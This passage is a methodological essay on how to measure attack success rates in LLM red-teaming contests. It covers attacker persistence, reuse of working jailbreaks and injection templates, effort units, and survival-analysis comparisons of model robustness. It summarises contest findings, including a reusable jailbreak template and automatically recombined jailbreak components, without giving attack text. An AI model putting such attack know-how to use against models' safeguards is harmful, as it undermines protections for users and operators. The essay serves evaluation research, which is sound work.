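Suppose half of a model's attackers succeed with probability 0.5 per attempt and the other half with probability 0.01. If everyone makes the same fixed number of attempts, the expected ASR is the average of the two probabilities, 25.5%. If everyone instead continues until they succeed, the strong attackers need two attempts on average and the weak ones need 100. One strong and one weak attacker together then average 102 attempts for two successes, so the pooled rate is about 2%.

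When every attacker keeps trying until their first success, the pooled rate converges on 1 ÷ E(1/p), the harmonic mean of the attackers' success probabilities. The harmonic mean is never higher than the ordinary average, and low values pull it down sharply. Here, the weak attackers make 98% of the attempts because the strong ones succeed and stop.

Between these extremes, the ASR depends on how patient people are:

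| Attackers stop at their first break or after | Pooled ASR |
|---|---|
| 1 attempt | 25.5% |
| 10 attempts | 9.5% |
| 100 attempts | 2.5% |
| No limit | 2.0% |

The model and the attackers' abilities are the same in every row. The model would therefore look over ten times as robust in a contest with patient attackers as in one where everyone tried once.

The stopping rule can also change which of two models looks more robust. Suppose that everyone has a 0.05 probability of breaking a second model on each attempt. Its pooled rate is 5% under any stopping rule. That is one fifth of the first model's rate when each person makes one attempt, but two and a half times the first model's rate when everyone persists until success. This reversal can happen even if the same people attack both models.

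The pooled rate of 2% is the reciprocal of 51, the mean number of attempts that a randomly chosen attacker needs for a first break, so it's a useful measure of effort. But it's a poor estimate of α, the chance of success per attempt, because stopping after success biases it downwards. Averaging the attackers' personal rates instead gives an estimate that is biased upwards.

The downward bias disappears if everyone has the same chance of success on every behaviour, or if each attacker makes a fixed number of attempts regardless of the results. The bias grows as attackers become more patient and more unequal. The same arithmetic applies to one attacker facing behaviours of unequal difficulty.

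An analyst can check whether attackers stop after succeeding by sorting the log by attacker, model, behaviour and attempt number, then looking at the last verdict in each sequence. If most sequences that contain a break end at that break, attackers are probably stopping when they succeed. Long sequences without a break show where the extra failures come from, but not why the attackers gave up.

### Attackers reuse what works

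Other attackers continue after breaking a model and reuse the attack that just worked, which makes their next attempt much more likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the models they had originally broken. For several models, including the Claude and GPT families that were hard to break during the contest, at least half of the attacks worked again. If one ordinary attempt in a hundred succeeds against a model, reusing a known attack could therefore raise the chance of success fiftyfold.

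Say that an attacker needs 100 attempts to find the first break and then sends 20 slight variations of the same text, half of which succeed. The attacker now has 11 breaks in 120 attempts, a rate of 9.2%, whereas stopping at the first break would have given 1%. More generally, if the first break takes K attempts and m repeats each succeed with probability r, the expected rate is

(1 + r × m) ÷ (K + m)

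As m grows, this approaches r. The ASR then mostly measures how reliably an attack works once somebody has it, and depends little on how hard the attack was to find.

Repeat breaks make a model look weaker than the difficulty of a first break would suggest. They also tend to widen the gap between broken and unbroken models, because an unbroken model has no repeats. Whether this counts as bias depends on the quantity being estimated. A company worried about one attacker sending the same email to thousands of inboxes should care a lot about r. But the number of repeats in a contest depends on what the organiser pays for, which has nothing to do with how many emails a criminal would send. Repeats add no information about the chance of a break within a budget or the share of behaviours ever broken.

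Even in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, where repeating a break earned no points, attackers could score by adapting a working attack to the next behaviour. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one template in which an attacker only had to replace the harmful request. It worked on 58% of the behaviours tested on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% of those tested on Llama 3.3 70B. Dozens of breaks may therefore come from a single discovery.

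Removing exact duplicates misses reused attacks that differ by even one word. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the largest family of near-identical attacks had 63 members and covered nine models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that people who repeat one strategy can skew the reported success rates for different strategies, but they kept the repeats because they saw no clearly right way to remove them. They also found that breaks on three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to accumulate faster somewhere between the 4,000th and 9,000th attempts. They suggest that attackers may have discovered effective strategies at that point and then reused them.

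To detect reuse, an analyst needs the text of each attack as well as the attacker, model, attempt number and verdict columns. A break followed by many more breaks with similar text is a strong sign of reuse. Without the text, the analyst can't tell whether an attacker found ten different weaknesses or used the same one ten times.

The distortion disappears if every attacker stops at the first break. An analyst can get the same effect by cutting each sequence off at its first break, which means discarding both the later attempts and the later breaks. In the example above, discarding only the later breaks would leave one break in 120 attempts, or 0.8%, which is too low. Discarding both gives 1%, but the log then looks as if everyone stopped after success, so the rate is biased downward when attackers differ.

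### A model joins late

Attackers learn during a contest, so a model that joins late faces better-prepared attackers. Suppose attackers would break either of two equally robust models on 2% of attempts in the first week, 4% in the second, 6% in the third and 8% in the fourth. If one model is present from the start and receives the same number of attempts every week, its ASR is 5%, while the model that joins for the last week has an ASR of 8%.

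Some of what attackers learn is specific attacks that they can reuse on other models. In the rerun by Dziemian and colleagues, the 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had broken the much weaker Qwen3 VL 235B never worked on Opus. So a model added late is in most danger when attackers have already spent weeks on a more robust one. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* warns that late entry may have inflated the attack success rate against OpenAI's o3.

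The same thing happens when individual attackers move from one model to another. In the invented log, Ana broke Fir in two attempts and Oak in one, but she attacked Oak three minutes after her success on Fir, perhaps with the same text. If she had started with Oak, she might have needed two attempts there as well.

Late entry usually makes a model look less robust, but it might do the reverse, because attackers have less time to learn how that particular model responds and the behaviours they try to elicit may have changed. GPT-5.1 entered the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena at the start of the second main wave, so its ASR covers only that wave. If the behaviours in that wave were harder to elicit than the earlier ones, GPT-5.1 would look too robust next to models that were also tested on the earlier ones.

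It's unclear how strong the learning effect was in that contest. Breaks grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model, apart from the periods of faster growth on some models. If attackers had been improving rapidly and nothing else had changed, breaks per attempt would have risen throughout. But attackers may have been improving while also running out of easy behaviours, and the two trends could have cancelled out. In that case, a model added late would have faced the better attackers while all of its easy behaviours were still unbroken.

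The time column shows which models were added late, and together with the attacker column it shows how much each person had practiced on other models beforehand. Comparing only attempts from the same week removes some of the bias but not all, because many of the people who found the older model easy will have broken it and left by then. The problem disappears if all models start together and attackers spread their practice evenly across them, or if practice on one model doesn't help them attack another.

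### Why more data doesn't help

With 1,000 attempts on each model, the usual 95% confidence intervals run from 7.3% to 10.9% for A and from 2.2% to 4.4% for B. If a contest a hundred times as large attracted the same mix of people, the intervals would shrink to between 8.9% and 9.3% for A and between 3.2% and 3.4% for B. The organiser would be even more confident in the wrong conclusion that B is more robust.

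An estimate's average squared error is the square of its bias plus its variance. The variance falls as the sample grows, but none of the biases above depends on the sample size. Adding attackers who behave similarly brings the ASR closer to the same wrong number. A longer contest can increase the bias, because it gives people more time to persist, learn and reuse attacks. In the stopping example, letting attackers continue for 100 attempts instead of ten produces far more data but moves the ASR from 9.5% to 2.5%, further from the α of 25.5%.

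Ordinary confidence intervals leave out some of the random error. Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 4.82% for scenarios with software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. Roughly 90,000 independent attempts would give an interval that narrow. But the 50 most active of the 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the contest's activity, and attempts by the same person tend to succeed or fail together. A second contest with different people could easily have produced a rate outside the interval.

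Similar numbers of attackers don't solve the problem either, just as equal numbers of attempts didn't for A and B. Dziemian and colleagues defend their ranking partly on the grounds that most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and that models with more attackers didn't have clearly higher ASRs. This makes it less likely that differences in popularity explain the ranking, but it doesn't show that each model's attackers were equally skilled or patient.

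More data can help if it comes from the group with too few attempts. B's expert rate is based on only 100 attempts, so if the true rates were unknown, its 95% interval would run from about 8% to 22% and include A's 10%. Another 800 expert attempts on B would narrow that interval to about a third of its width, but another 100,000 novice attempts wouldn't narrow it at all. The organiser also has to record enough to tell expert attempts from novice ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that analysts often can't correct a flawed comparison afterwards unless the logs are very detailed. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their own case study because the existing logs weren't sufficient.

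## Units of attacker effort

In the invented log, Ben made three attempts on Oak in three minutes, while Cleo made two on Fir over almost two and a half hours. Ben put in more effort measured by attempts, but Cleo probably put in more measured by hours. Because a success rate divides breaks by effort, the choice of unit can change which model looks more robust, even when everyone agrees on the verdicts.

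### Effort instead of time

Security researchers met this problem long before language models. Engineers usually describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails, and Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, tried to describe security in the same way. They concluded that time was rarely the right variable, since a system that nobody attacks can go for years without a breach and still be easy to break into. They proposed measuring the effort that attackers spend. If E is the effort needed for the next breach, the system's security function is

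R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the chance that it withstands an attack of size e. With effort in attempts, this is 1 − F(b), where F(b) is the chance of a break within a budget of b attempts.

Measuring effort also splits the problem into two parts: how many breaches a given effort causes, and how much effort attackers make in a month. A robustness ranking concerns only the first. Littlewood and colleagues wanted effort to include money, time, experience and ability, as well as what the attacker had learned by practising on a different system. They also included bribery, which takes no time but works better the more the attacker pays.

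Measuring all this was hard. In *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting*, Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues (1993) invited computer engineering students at Chalmers University of Technology to break into a network of 22 workstations that other people were using as normal. Thirteen students took part over seven weeks and filled in forms about their time, resources and results. Some counted planning time, while others counted only the time they spent interacting with the system. Several worked on more than one attack at once and couldn't say how long each had taken.

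The automatic log didn't fill these gaps. It recorded more than 73,000 commands, but software had issued most of them, and the students did some of their work on outside computers. One password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations, which took about 528 machine-hours but very little human work. The students had also downloaded several of their tools for free, so even a perfect record of their hours would have left out the work of writing those tools.

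*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to propose that attackers go through three phases. Successful attacks are rare in the learning phase, considerably more common in the standard attack phase, and rare in the innovative phase. A companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any breach in the learning phase mostly to luck.

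Within the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, so the chance of a breach in the next hour didn't depend on how long the attacker had already waited. Ten hours of work therefore produced about ten times as many breaches as one. Dividing breaches by hours makes sense within that phase, but not across all three phases. A contest that gives each participant 25 minutes per model, as GSMA's does, might test many beginners while they are still learning.

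### What each unit measures

A contest organiser can measure attacker effort in six obvious units, but people can distort all of them, deliberately or not. Tokens, in the table below, are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.

| Unit | What it captures | What it leaves out | How people can distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How often someone tested the model | Thought between attempts, practice elsewhere | Sending many hopeless attempts lowers the ASR |
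| Judged submissions | Attempts that the attacker considered promising | Failures that the attacker discarded | Submitting only near-certain successes raises the rate |
| Active hours | Persistence and some of the thinking | Skill, work away from the platform | Leaving a session open adds hours |
| Tokens or computation | The machine work behind an attack | Human ideas | Padding attacks with filler makes breaks look costlier |
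| Money | Labour and machines in one figure | Unpaid time, free tools | Raising a model's price makes it look costlier to break |
| Number of attackers | How many people contributed ideas | How hard each of them tried | One person can open several accounts |

Attempts are the easiest unit to count because the platform already logs them, but they can differ greatly in size. A ten-message conversation could count as one attempt or ten. Dziemian and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena by allowing only one turn per attempt. They also showed attackers the conversation so far and told them exactly which action the model had to take. Real attackers would have to find out much of this themselves, so the Arena's attempt counts leave out that work.

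An attempt may not test the model. In the Arena, breaks on SecAlign 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, stopped accumulating for a while. Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a temporary problem with access to the model. Their graph plots breaks against attempts rather than time, so people apparently kept making attempts that had no chance of success. Counting these attempts as failures would overstate SecAlign's robustness.

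Computation works better as a unit for automated attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* criticises tests that allow every attack method the same number of queries, because the amount of computation that methods use can vary by orders of magnitude. It proposes counting floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. This would be a poor unit for Cleo, though, since two hours of thinking require no floating-point operations.

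In the Arena, dividing breaks by submissions instead of attempts raises the overall break rate from 3.2% to 12.8%. A break took about 31 attempts or eight submissions, and the 464 participants averaged almost 19 breaks each. The sponsors paid $4.63 per break (a $40,000 prize pool divided by 8,648 breaks), but this is weak evidence of what a criminal would have to spend.

The fourfold difference between the two rates wouldn't affect a ranking if it were the same for every model. But attackers may submit a larger share of their attempts on some models than on others. Suppose two models, Elm and Ash, each receive 10,000 attempts:

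| | Elm | Ash |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Breaks | 200 | 300 |
| Breaks per attempt | 2% | 3% |
| Breaks per submission | 20% | 10% |

Elm is more robust per attempt but less robust per submission. This could happen if failed attacks on Elm mostly end in plain refusals, which attackers don't submit, while Ash often carries out the forbidden action but lets the user notice. Attackers would then submit many doubtful cases on Ash, and the judge would reject most of them. The rate per submission partly measures how well attackers can predict the judge's verdict, so attempts are the safer denominator for a ranking.

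### A price for breaking a model

Money is an attractive unit because it can measure the effort of both people and machines. The research nonprofit FAR.AI used it to compare four models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It split known jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) into components and built a tool that recombined the components automatically. It then ran several hundred thousand prompts, testing every model under the same conditions. For each model, it estimated how much an attacker using the tool would spend to find a universal jailbreak, which FAR.AI defines as one that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as cyber attacks.

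Grok 4.5 was the cheapest to break, at $58 for an attack that worked in every domain and $24 for cyber attacks alone. Breaking Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

The $14,000 is a lower bound, so the true cost could be $15,000 or a million, or no successful attack may exist. The bound supports the conclusion that these two models are at least 240 times as expensive to break by this method as Grok 4.5, but it doesn't show which of the two is more robust. Such bounds are also expensive to establish. If the chance of success per dollar is constant, an attacker who spends B dollars without success can conclude with 95% confidence only that the average cost of a success is above B ÷ 3, so a bound of $14,000 requires $42,000 of failed attacks.

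The same tool attacked every model, so none of the differences come from attackers choosing an easier target or losing patience. But FAR.AI cautions that the prices measure only how hard it is to find an attack with its own tool and are not market prices. They also assume a low-effort attacker, and on some models expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold.

Some of the components came from public forums and code repositories, where anyone could find them in about fifteen minutes. The $58 therefore excludes the work of inventing them, just as the Chalmers students' hours excluded the work of building their free tools. If the price of an attack includes query fees, a developer could raise that price by charging customers more, without making the model any safer.

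### Adjusting for unequal effort

A common way to adjust for effort is a rate model, which treats breaks as a count that grows in proportion to effort. If an attacker spends effort e on model j, the expected number of breaks, μ, is given by

log μ = log e + βⱼ

where βⱼ describes how vulnerable the model is. Statisticians call log e an offset, meaning a term with a coefficient of exactly 1. Taking exponentials gives μ = e × exp(βⱼ), so exp(βⱼ) is the expected number of breaks per unit of effort. If breaks follow a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, the best estimate of exp(βⱼ) is simply total breaks divided by total effort.

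An analyst can add terms to the rate model, for example for the behaviour or the week, to compare models on the same behaviours in the same week. The confidence intervals need to be wider than the Poisson distribution implies, because one person's breaks tend to cluster.

Success at k is the share of cases in which an attacker gets at least one break within k attempts, so it estimates F(b) for a budget of k. When the attempts are interchangeable, as with a program that starts afresh each time, a longer run also provides information about smaller budgets. If c of n attempts succeeded, then for any k up to n,

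success at k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts drawn at random from the run are all failures. With two successes in ten attempts, success at 3 is 1 − 56 ÷ 120, or 53%.

This formula doesn't suit most contest logs, because people learn from one attempt to the next and often stop when they succeed. For someone who stops at the first break, on attempt n, the formula estimates success at 1 as 1/n, which brings back the upward bias from averaging personal success rates. It is better to use each attacker's first k attempts in order. Anyone who quit before k attempts without a break is neither a success nor a clear failure, and survival methods treat such records as censored.

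Rarefaction answers a different question, which is how many distinct behaviours attackers would have broken with less effort. Ecologists use it to compare the number of species in samples of different sizes, since a larger sample nearly always contains more. Suppose a model received N attempts, and mᵢ of them broke behaviour i. In a random subsample of n attempts, the expected number of distinct behaviours broken is

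Sₙ = Σ [1 − C(N − mᵢ, n) ÷ C(N, n)]

with the sum running over all behaviours. Each term is the same calculation as success at k, applied to one behaviour. For example, if 1,000 attempts on a model broke one behaviour 40 times, another five times and a third once, a random half of those attempts would contain the first almost certainly, the second with a probability of 97% and the third with a probability of 50%. The expected total is 2.47 behaviours. Simply halving the three behaviours would give 1.5, which is far too low.

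In the Arena, attackers broke Gemini 2.5 Pro on all 37 behaviours in about 19,600 attempts and Claude Opus 4.5 on 13 of 37 in about 12,000. Rarefying Gemini's log to 12,000 attempts would hardly change its total, because a behaviour with five breaks would have less than a 1% chance of losing all of them, and Gemini averaged about 45 breaks per behaviour. The difference in attempts therefore doesn't explain why attackers broke so many more behaviours on Gemini.

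Rarefaction would matter far more in the 2025 Agent Red Teaming Challenge, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet received over eight times as many attempts as o3. If Claude had five breaks on some behaviour, a random subsample of its attempts, equal in number to o3's, would include at least one of those breaks about 46% of the time.

These calculations assume that attempts in a smaller contest would resemble a random subsample of those in the larger one. But a smaller contest might have fewer people, or the same people giving up sooner. An analyst can imitate a contest with fewer people by sampling attackers at random, with all their attempts, instead of sampling single attempts. This also keeps each person's related breaks together.

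### When more effort brings less

Dividing breaks by effort assumes that twice the effort produces twice the breaks. If returns diminish, this unfairly favors the model that attackers worked on longest. Suppose the expected number of breaks after e attempts is √e on Elm and 1.5 × √e on Ash, so that Ash yields 50% more breaks than Elm at equal effort. If Elm receives 100 attempts and Ash 400, the expected number of breaks is 10 on Elm (10%) and 30 on Ash (7.5%), so Ash looks more robust only because people attacked it more.

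Returns diminish especially quickly when organisers count distinct behaviours, because their number is limited. Attackers broke 1.9 behaviours per thousand attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1 on Claude Opus 4.5. They had already broken all 37 behaviours on Gemini, so doubling the attempts would have halved its rate to 0.94, below that of Opus. Gemini would then have ranked as the more robust model by this measure, even if every additional attack had succeeded.

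Littlewood and colleagues saw reasons why the chance of a breach per unit of effort might fall or rise as an attacker continues. Attackers probably try their most promising ideas first, which should lower the chance over time, but they also learn from failure, which should raise it. For example, someone guessing among 10,000 possible passwords without repeating any has a 1 in 10,000 chance on the first guess and a 1 in 5,000 chance after 5,000 failures. Littlewood and colleagues thought the two effects might roughly cancel, and they left the question to experiment.

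They also asked whether it makes sense to add up different people's effort. If everyone has the same constant chance λ of a breach per unit of effort, independently of the others, the system withstands n attackers who spend e₁ to eₙ with probability

R(e₁, …, eₙ) = exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ))

Only the total number of attempts matters here, so a hundred people who each try once are as dangerous as one person who tries a hundred times. Littlewood and colleagues considered this assumption very naive. The hundred people are more dangerous if first ideas are best, provided they don't all have the same idea, but the one person is more dangerous if learning matters more. If an organiser reports only the number of attempts, readers lack information they need, some of which the number of attackers would provide.

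In the Arena, breaks on each model grew roughly in proportion to attempts, but this doesn't show that individual attackers had constant returns. As Littlewood and colleagues pointed out, when many attackers arrive one after another and each makes a small effort, breaches can occur at a steady overall rate even if each attacker's chance of success falls with further effort. New behaviours in the Arena's second main wave could also have helped keep the break rate steady.

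An analyst can test for diminishing returns by letting the data determine the coefficient on log effort:

log μ = γ log e + βⱼ

A γ of 1 means that breaks grow in proportion to effort, and a γ of 0.5 means that they grow with its square root, as they do for Elm and Ash. But an estimate of γ that comes from comparing different attackers can be badly wrong. If everyone has the same constant chance per attempt and stops at the first break, everyone ends up with exactly one break, whether they made two attempts or two hundred. The estimate of γ is then zero, even though the chance of success never fell. A better check follows the same people over time and compares their chance of a first break at, for example, the fifth and fiftieth attempts. Where returns do diminish, comparing models at the same amount of effort is safer than dividing breaks by different amounts of effort.

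### More attempts on the harder model

*IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) reports an OpenAI experiment with unusually good data on effort. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to follow an instruction hierarchy, obeying the system's operator over the user when their instructions conflict. They then had 127 paid workers in the United States attack three systems: the original model, the hardened model, and the hardened model with a monitor that checked its answers. They asked each worker to attack ten combinations of a system and a type of task, such as getting the model to reveal a secret PIN.

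The payments encouraged people to persist on hard targets. For every worker on a combination, OpenAI added $30 to a bounty, which everyone who succeeded split equally. The bounty was usually $510, so a lone winner on a hard target could take all of it, while ten winners on an easy one would get $51 each. Splitting the bounty also discouraged workers from telling one another what worked.

| System | Tasks | Mean attempts per task | Success rate per task | Published rate per attempt | Success rate ÷ mean attempts |
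|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 271 | 32.84 | 36.2% | 1.5% | 1.10% |
| Hardened | 265 | 52.39 | 11.7% | 0.4% | 0.22% |
| Hardened, with monitor | 268 | 43.08 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.16% |

Workers made about 60% more attempts per task on the hardened model than on the original and succeeded less than a third as often. Guo and colleagues conclude that the workers put more effort into the hardened model. If workers stopped when they succeeded, some of the increase would have happened anyway, because success takes more attempts on a harder model. Suppose each worker had a constant chance of success per attempt and would give up after the same number of failures on either model. The original model's results then imply a limit of about 41 attempts, which would have produced an average of 39 on the hardened model. The actual average was 52, so the workers probably persisted longer.

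The published rates per attempt for the original and hardened models are higher than the success rate divided by the mean number of attempts. Guo and colleagues don't explain how they calculated them, so the two explanations here are guesses. They may have worked out a rate for each task and averaged the results, which inflates the figure when people stop once they succeed. The successful tasks would then need an average rate of about 4.1%, or one success in 24 attempts, to produce the 1.5% for the original model, so few of them could have been broken quickly. Or they may have counted repeated breaks on the same task, in which case the published rates imply about 1.4 breaks per successful task on the original model and 1.8 on the hardened one.

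The three systems rank in the same order under every calculation, but the size of the improvement varies. Hardening reduced success by a factor of 3.1 per task, about 3.8 by the published rates per attempt, and 4.9 when successful tasks are divided by total attempts. Adding the monitor reduced success per task by 39% but success per attempt by only 26%, because workers made fewer attempts on the monitored system. Workers succeeded on about 31 tasks without the monitor and 19 with it, so chance could account for much of this difference.

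Ten combinations for each of 127 workers would make 1,270 tasks, but the results cover only 804. If workers looked at some of the missing tasks and skipped them as hopeless, no count of attempts would include those tasks.

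## Time to first break

Dividing breaks by attempts gives a failure the same weight whether the attacker later succeeded or gave up. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, treats these cases differently. In most medical studies, some patients move away and others are still alive at the end. Survival methods use the time researchers observed these patients, without guessing their dates of death. Attackers who quit without a break pose the same problem.

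### From log to survival curve

The analyst first reduces the log to one record for each combination of attacker, model and behaviour. The record holds the number of attempts up to and including the first break, or the total if there was no break. In the invented log, Ana's record on Fir is a break at attempt 2, while Ben's on Oak is three attempts without a break. Statisticians call Ben's record censored, because it shows only that he would have needed more than three attempts. If he had come back to Oak the next day, his new attempts would have continued the same record.

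Let T again be the number of attempts a pairing needs for its first break. Three functions describe it:

Hazard: h(k) = P(T = k | T ≥ k)

Survival: S(k) = P(T > k) = (1 − h(1)) × … × (1 − h(k))

Cumulative incidence: F(k) = 1 − S(k)

The hazard at attempt k is the chance that this attempt breaks a pairing that was unbroken until then. The survival curve gives the share of pairings still unbroken after k attempts. The cumulative incidence is the share broken by then, or the chance of a break within a budget of k attempts. Hours or money can replace attempts as the measure of effort if every record uses the same unit.

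*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a single prompt that a program sends to a model repeatedly, where T is the number of responses until an unsafe one appears. If the responses are independent, the hazard is constant and T carries the same information as the success rate. But T is still meaningful when the chance of success changes between attempts, for example because an attacker rewrites the prompt after each failure.

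### Ten attackers, three breaks

Suppose ten attackers try to elicit the same behaviour from a model called Larch. Three succeed, at attempts 3, 8 and 20. The other seven quit without breaking the model: two after 5 attempts, one after 12 and four after 30.

The standard way to estimate the survival curve is the Kaplan-Meier method, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. At each attempt number where someone breaks the model, the analyst multiplies the curve's previous value by the share of remaining attackers who failed on that attempt.

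| Attempt | Attackers still trying | Breaks | Share who failed | Survival curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 0.900 |
| 8 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.771 |
| 20 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.617 |

An estimated 38% of attackers would break Larch by attempt 30 if nobody quit earlier. The raw share is 3 out of 10, or 30%, which is correct only if all three early quitters would have kept failing until attempt 30. Leaving those three out gives 3 out of 7, or 43%, which is too high because it ignores their failed attempts before quitting.

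The Kaplan-Meier method in effect divides the weight of each attacker who quits equally among those who continue. Every attacker starts with a weight of 0.1. When two quit after attempt 5, the remaining seven split the quitters' combined weight of 0.2, so the break at attempt 8 lowers the curve by 0.129 instead of 0.1.

This is fair only if the attackers who quit had the same prospects as those who continued. If they quit because they were making no progress, 38% is too high, and correcting it requires more information about why attackers quit. Without any assumption about the three who quit early, the share broken by attempt 30 could be anywhere from 30% to 60%.

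Davidov and colleagues can satisfy this assumption by setting a limit on the number of responses for each prompt before they start. The limit may depend on the prompt, but they can't change it after seeing the responses, because the stopping point would then depend on how well the attack was going. Contest participants, by contrast, read each response before deciding whether to continue.

Ten attackers also leave a lot of room for chance. The usual formula for the variance of the curve, due to Major Greenwood, is

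Var(S(k)) = S(k)² × Σ d ÷ (n(n − d))

where the sum runs over the attempts with breaks up to k, d is the number of breaks and n the number of attackers still trying. For Larch, this gives a standard error of 0.18 at attempt 30. A 95% interval, calculated on a transformed scale so that it stays between 0 and 1, puts the share broken between 14% and 79%. Greenwood's formula also treats the records as independent. In a contest, one person may contribute hundreds of pairings, so it's better to get the interval by resampling whole attackers.

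### Comparing two models

Suppose ten similar attackers try the same behaviour on another model, Yew. Six succeed, at attempts 2, 4, 6, 10, 15 and 25. One quits after 7 attempts and three after 30. The Kaplan-Meier estimate of the share of attackers who break the model by attempt 30 is 65% for Yew, compared with 38% for Larch.

Royston and Parmar (2011), in *Survival analysis*, describe the log-rank test as the usual way to compare two such curves in medical trials. The test calculates how many of the breaks to expect on Larch if the two models were equally robust. When a break occurred at attempt 6, seven attackers were still trying Larch and eight were still trying Yew, so Larch's expected share of that break is 7/15, or 0.47. Over all nine breaks, Larch's expected total is 4.6, and its actual total was 3. A difference at least this large would arise by chance about 29% of the time, so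 the test gives no good reason to think Larch is more robust.

The precision of the log-rank test depends mainly on the number of breaks. The most robust models in a contest are therefore hard to rank, since even a huge number of attempts on them may produce few breaks. When the log covers several behaviours, the analyst calculates the expected breaks within each behaviour and adds them up, so that a model doesn't look weak just because people attacked it on easy behaviours.

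To estimate the size of the difference, or to adjust for other things such as the week, the analyst needs a regression model. The simplest is a discrete-time model, which is an ordinary logistic regression with one row for each attempt up to the first break:

log[h(k) ÷ (1 − h(k))] = a(k) + c_b + βⱼ

Here a(k) lets the hazard change with the attempt number, c_b describes how easy behaviour b is to elicit, and βⱼ describes how vulnerable model j is. A contest log already has one row per attempt, so it needs little preparation.

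The Cox model, which the statistician David Cox introduced in 1972, multiplies hazards instead:

h(k) = h_b(k) × exp(βⱼ)

In this version, stratified by behaviour, each behaviour has its own baseline hazard h_b(k), which can vary in any way with effort and which the analyst doesn't have to estimate. Each time a pairing breaks, the calculation compares it only with pairings on the same behaviour that had reached the same attempt unbroken. A behaviour that nobody breaks on any model therefore doesn't affect the result.

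The ratio of two models' hazards is called the hazard ratio. For Larch relative to Yew, the Cox estimate is 0.48, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 1.9. So an attacker who hasn't yet succeeded is about half as likely to break Larch on the next attempt as to break Yew. This doesn't mean that half as many attackers will ever break Larch. If the ratio is constant, and the hazard per attempt is small, then approximately

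S_Larch(k) = S_Yew(k)^0.48

The formula gives 40% for Larch when attackers have broken Yew in 65% of pairings, and 89% once they have broken Yew in 99%.

A hazard ratio can also make a difference in effort seem larger than it is. *Assessment of proportional hazard assumption in aggregate data*, a review of medical trials, compared hazard ratios with ratios of average survival time up to a limit and found that the hazard ratios consistently suggested larger effects. In one trial, the hazard ratio was 0.48, but this average was 4.88 months in one group and 7.24 in the other, a ratio of 0.67.

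### When hazards cross

A single hazard ratio is a good summary only if the ratio stays roughly constant as effort grows, which statisticians call proportional hazards. The two models whose ranking reversed as the budget grew violate this assumption badly. Every attempt on model A succeeded with probability 0.02, while attempts on model B succeeded with probability 0.5 on a tenth of the behaviours and zero on the rest. Averaged over behaviours, B's hazard is 5.0% on the first attempt, 2.6% on the second and 1.4% on the third, while A's stays at 2%.

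A Cox model that pooled the behaviours would give a hazard ratio that depends on when attackers give up. In a very large contest, the hazard ratio of B relative to A would be about 1.5 if everyone gave up after three failures and about 0.06 if they gave up after a hundred. Stratifying by behaviour wouldn't fix this, because B is 25 times as vulnerable as A on some behaviours and invulnerable on the others.

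The restricted mean, R(L), doesn't need proportional hazards. Royston and Parmar (2013), in *Restricted mean survival time*, recommend considering it as an alternative to the hazard ratio in trials. It equals the area under the survival curve up to the limit L. Larch's curve stays at 1 for three attempts, at 0.9 for five, at 0.771 for twelve and at 0.617 for the last ten, so

R(30) = 3 × 1 + 5 × 0.9 + 12 × 0.771 + 10 × 0.617 = 22.9

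The same calculation for Yew gives 17.5, so attackers who stop at their first break or after 30 attempts would make an average of 5.4 more attempts on Larch than on Yew. *Statistical Issues and Lessons Learned From COVID-19 Clinical Trials* likewise interprets such differences as the average survival time gained during a fixed period.

The limit is necessary because nobody made more than 30 attempts on Larch. The full mean depends on what would have happened after the 30th attempt, and *Estimation of Heterogeneous Restricted Mean Survival Time Using Random Forest* points out that it can't always be estimated from censored data.

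An organiser should choose the limit before seeing the results, because it can decide the winner, as it did for A and B. *Analyzing differences between restricted mean survival time curves using pseudo-values* (Ambrogi, Iacobelli and Andersen, 2022) deals with crossing curves by analysing the difference in restricted means as a curve over time, instead of at a single limit. For a contest, it would be enough to know the share broken at a few stated budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts, and the number of attackers still trying at each.

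### Charging failures the full budget

Many tests of automated attacks calculate mean effort without survival analysis. In *JailbreakSkill*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2026) allowed several attack methods up to ten calls to the target model per harmful request. Like He and colleagues, they counted every failure as using the full budget. The resulting mean is exactly the restricted mean with a limit of ten, because every failed attack used all ten calls.

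Their results also show why it's useful to report both mean effort and success rate. On one set of requests, one method succeeded on 54.6% and needed 6.74 calls on average, while another succeeded slightly less often (53.6%) but needed fewer calls (6.26).

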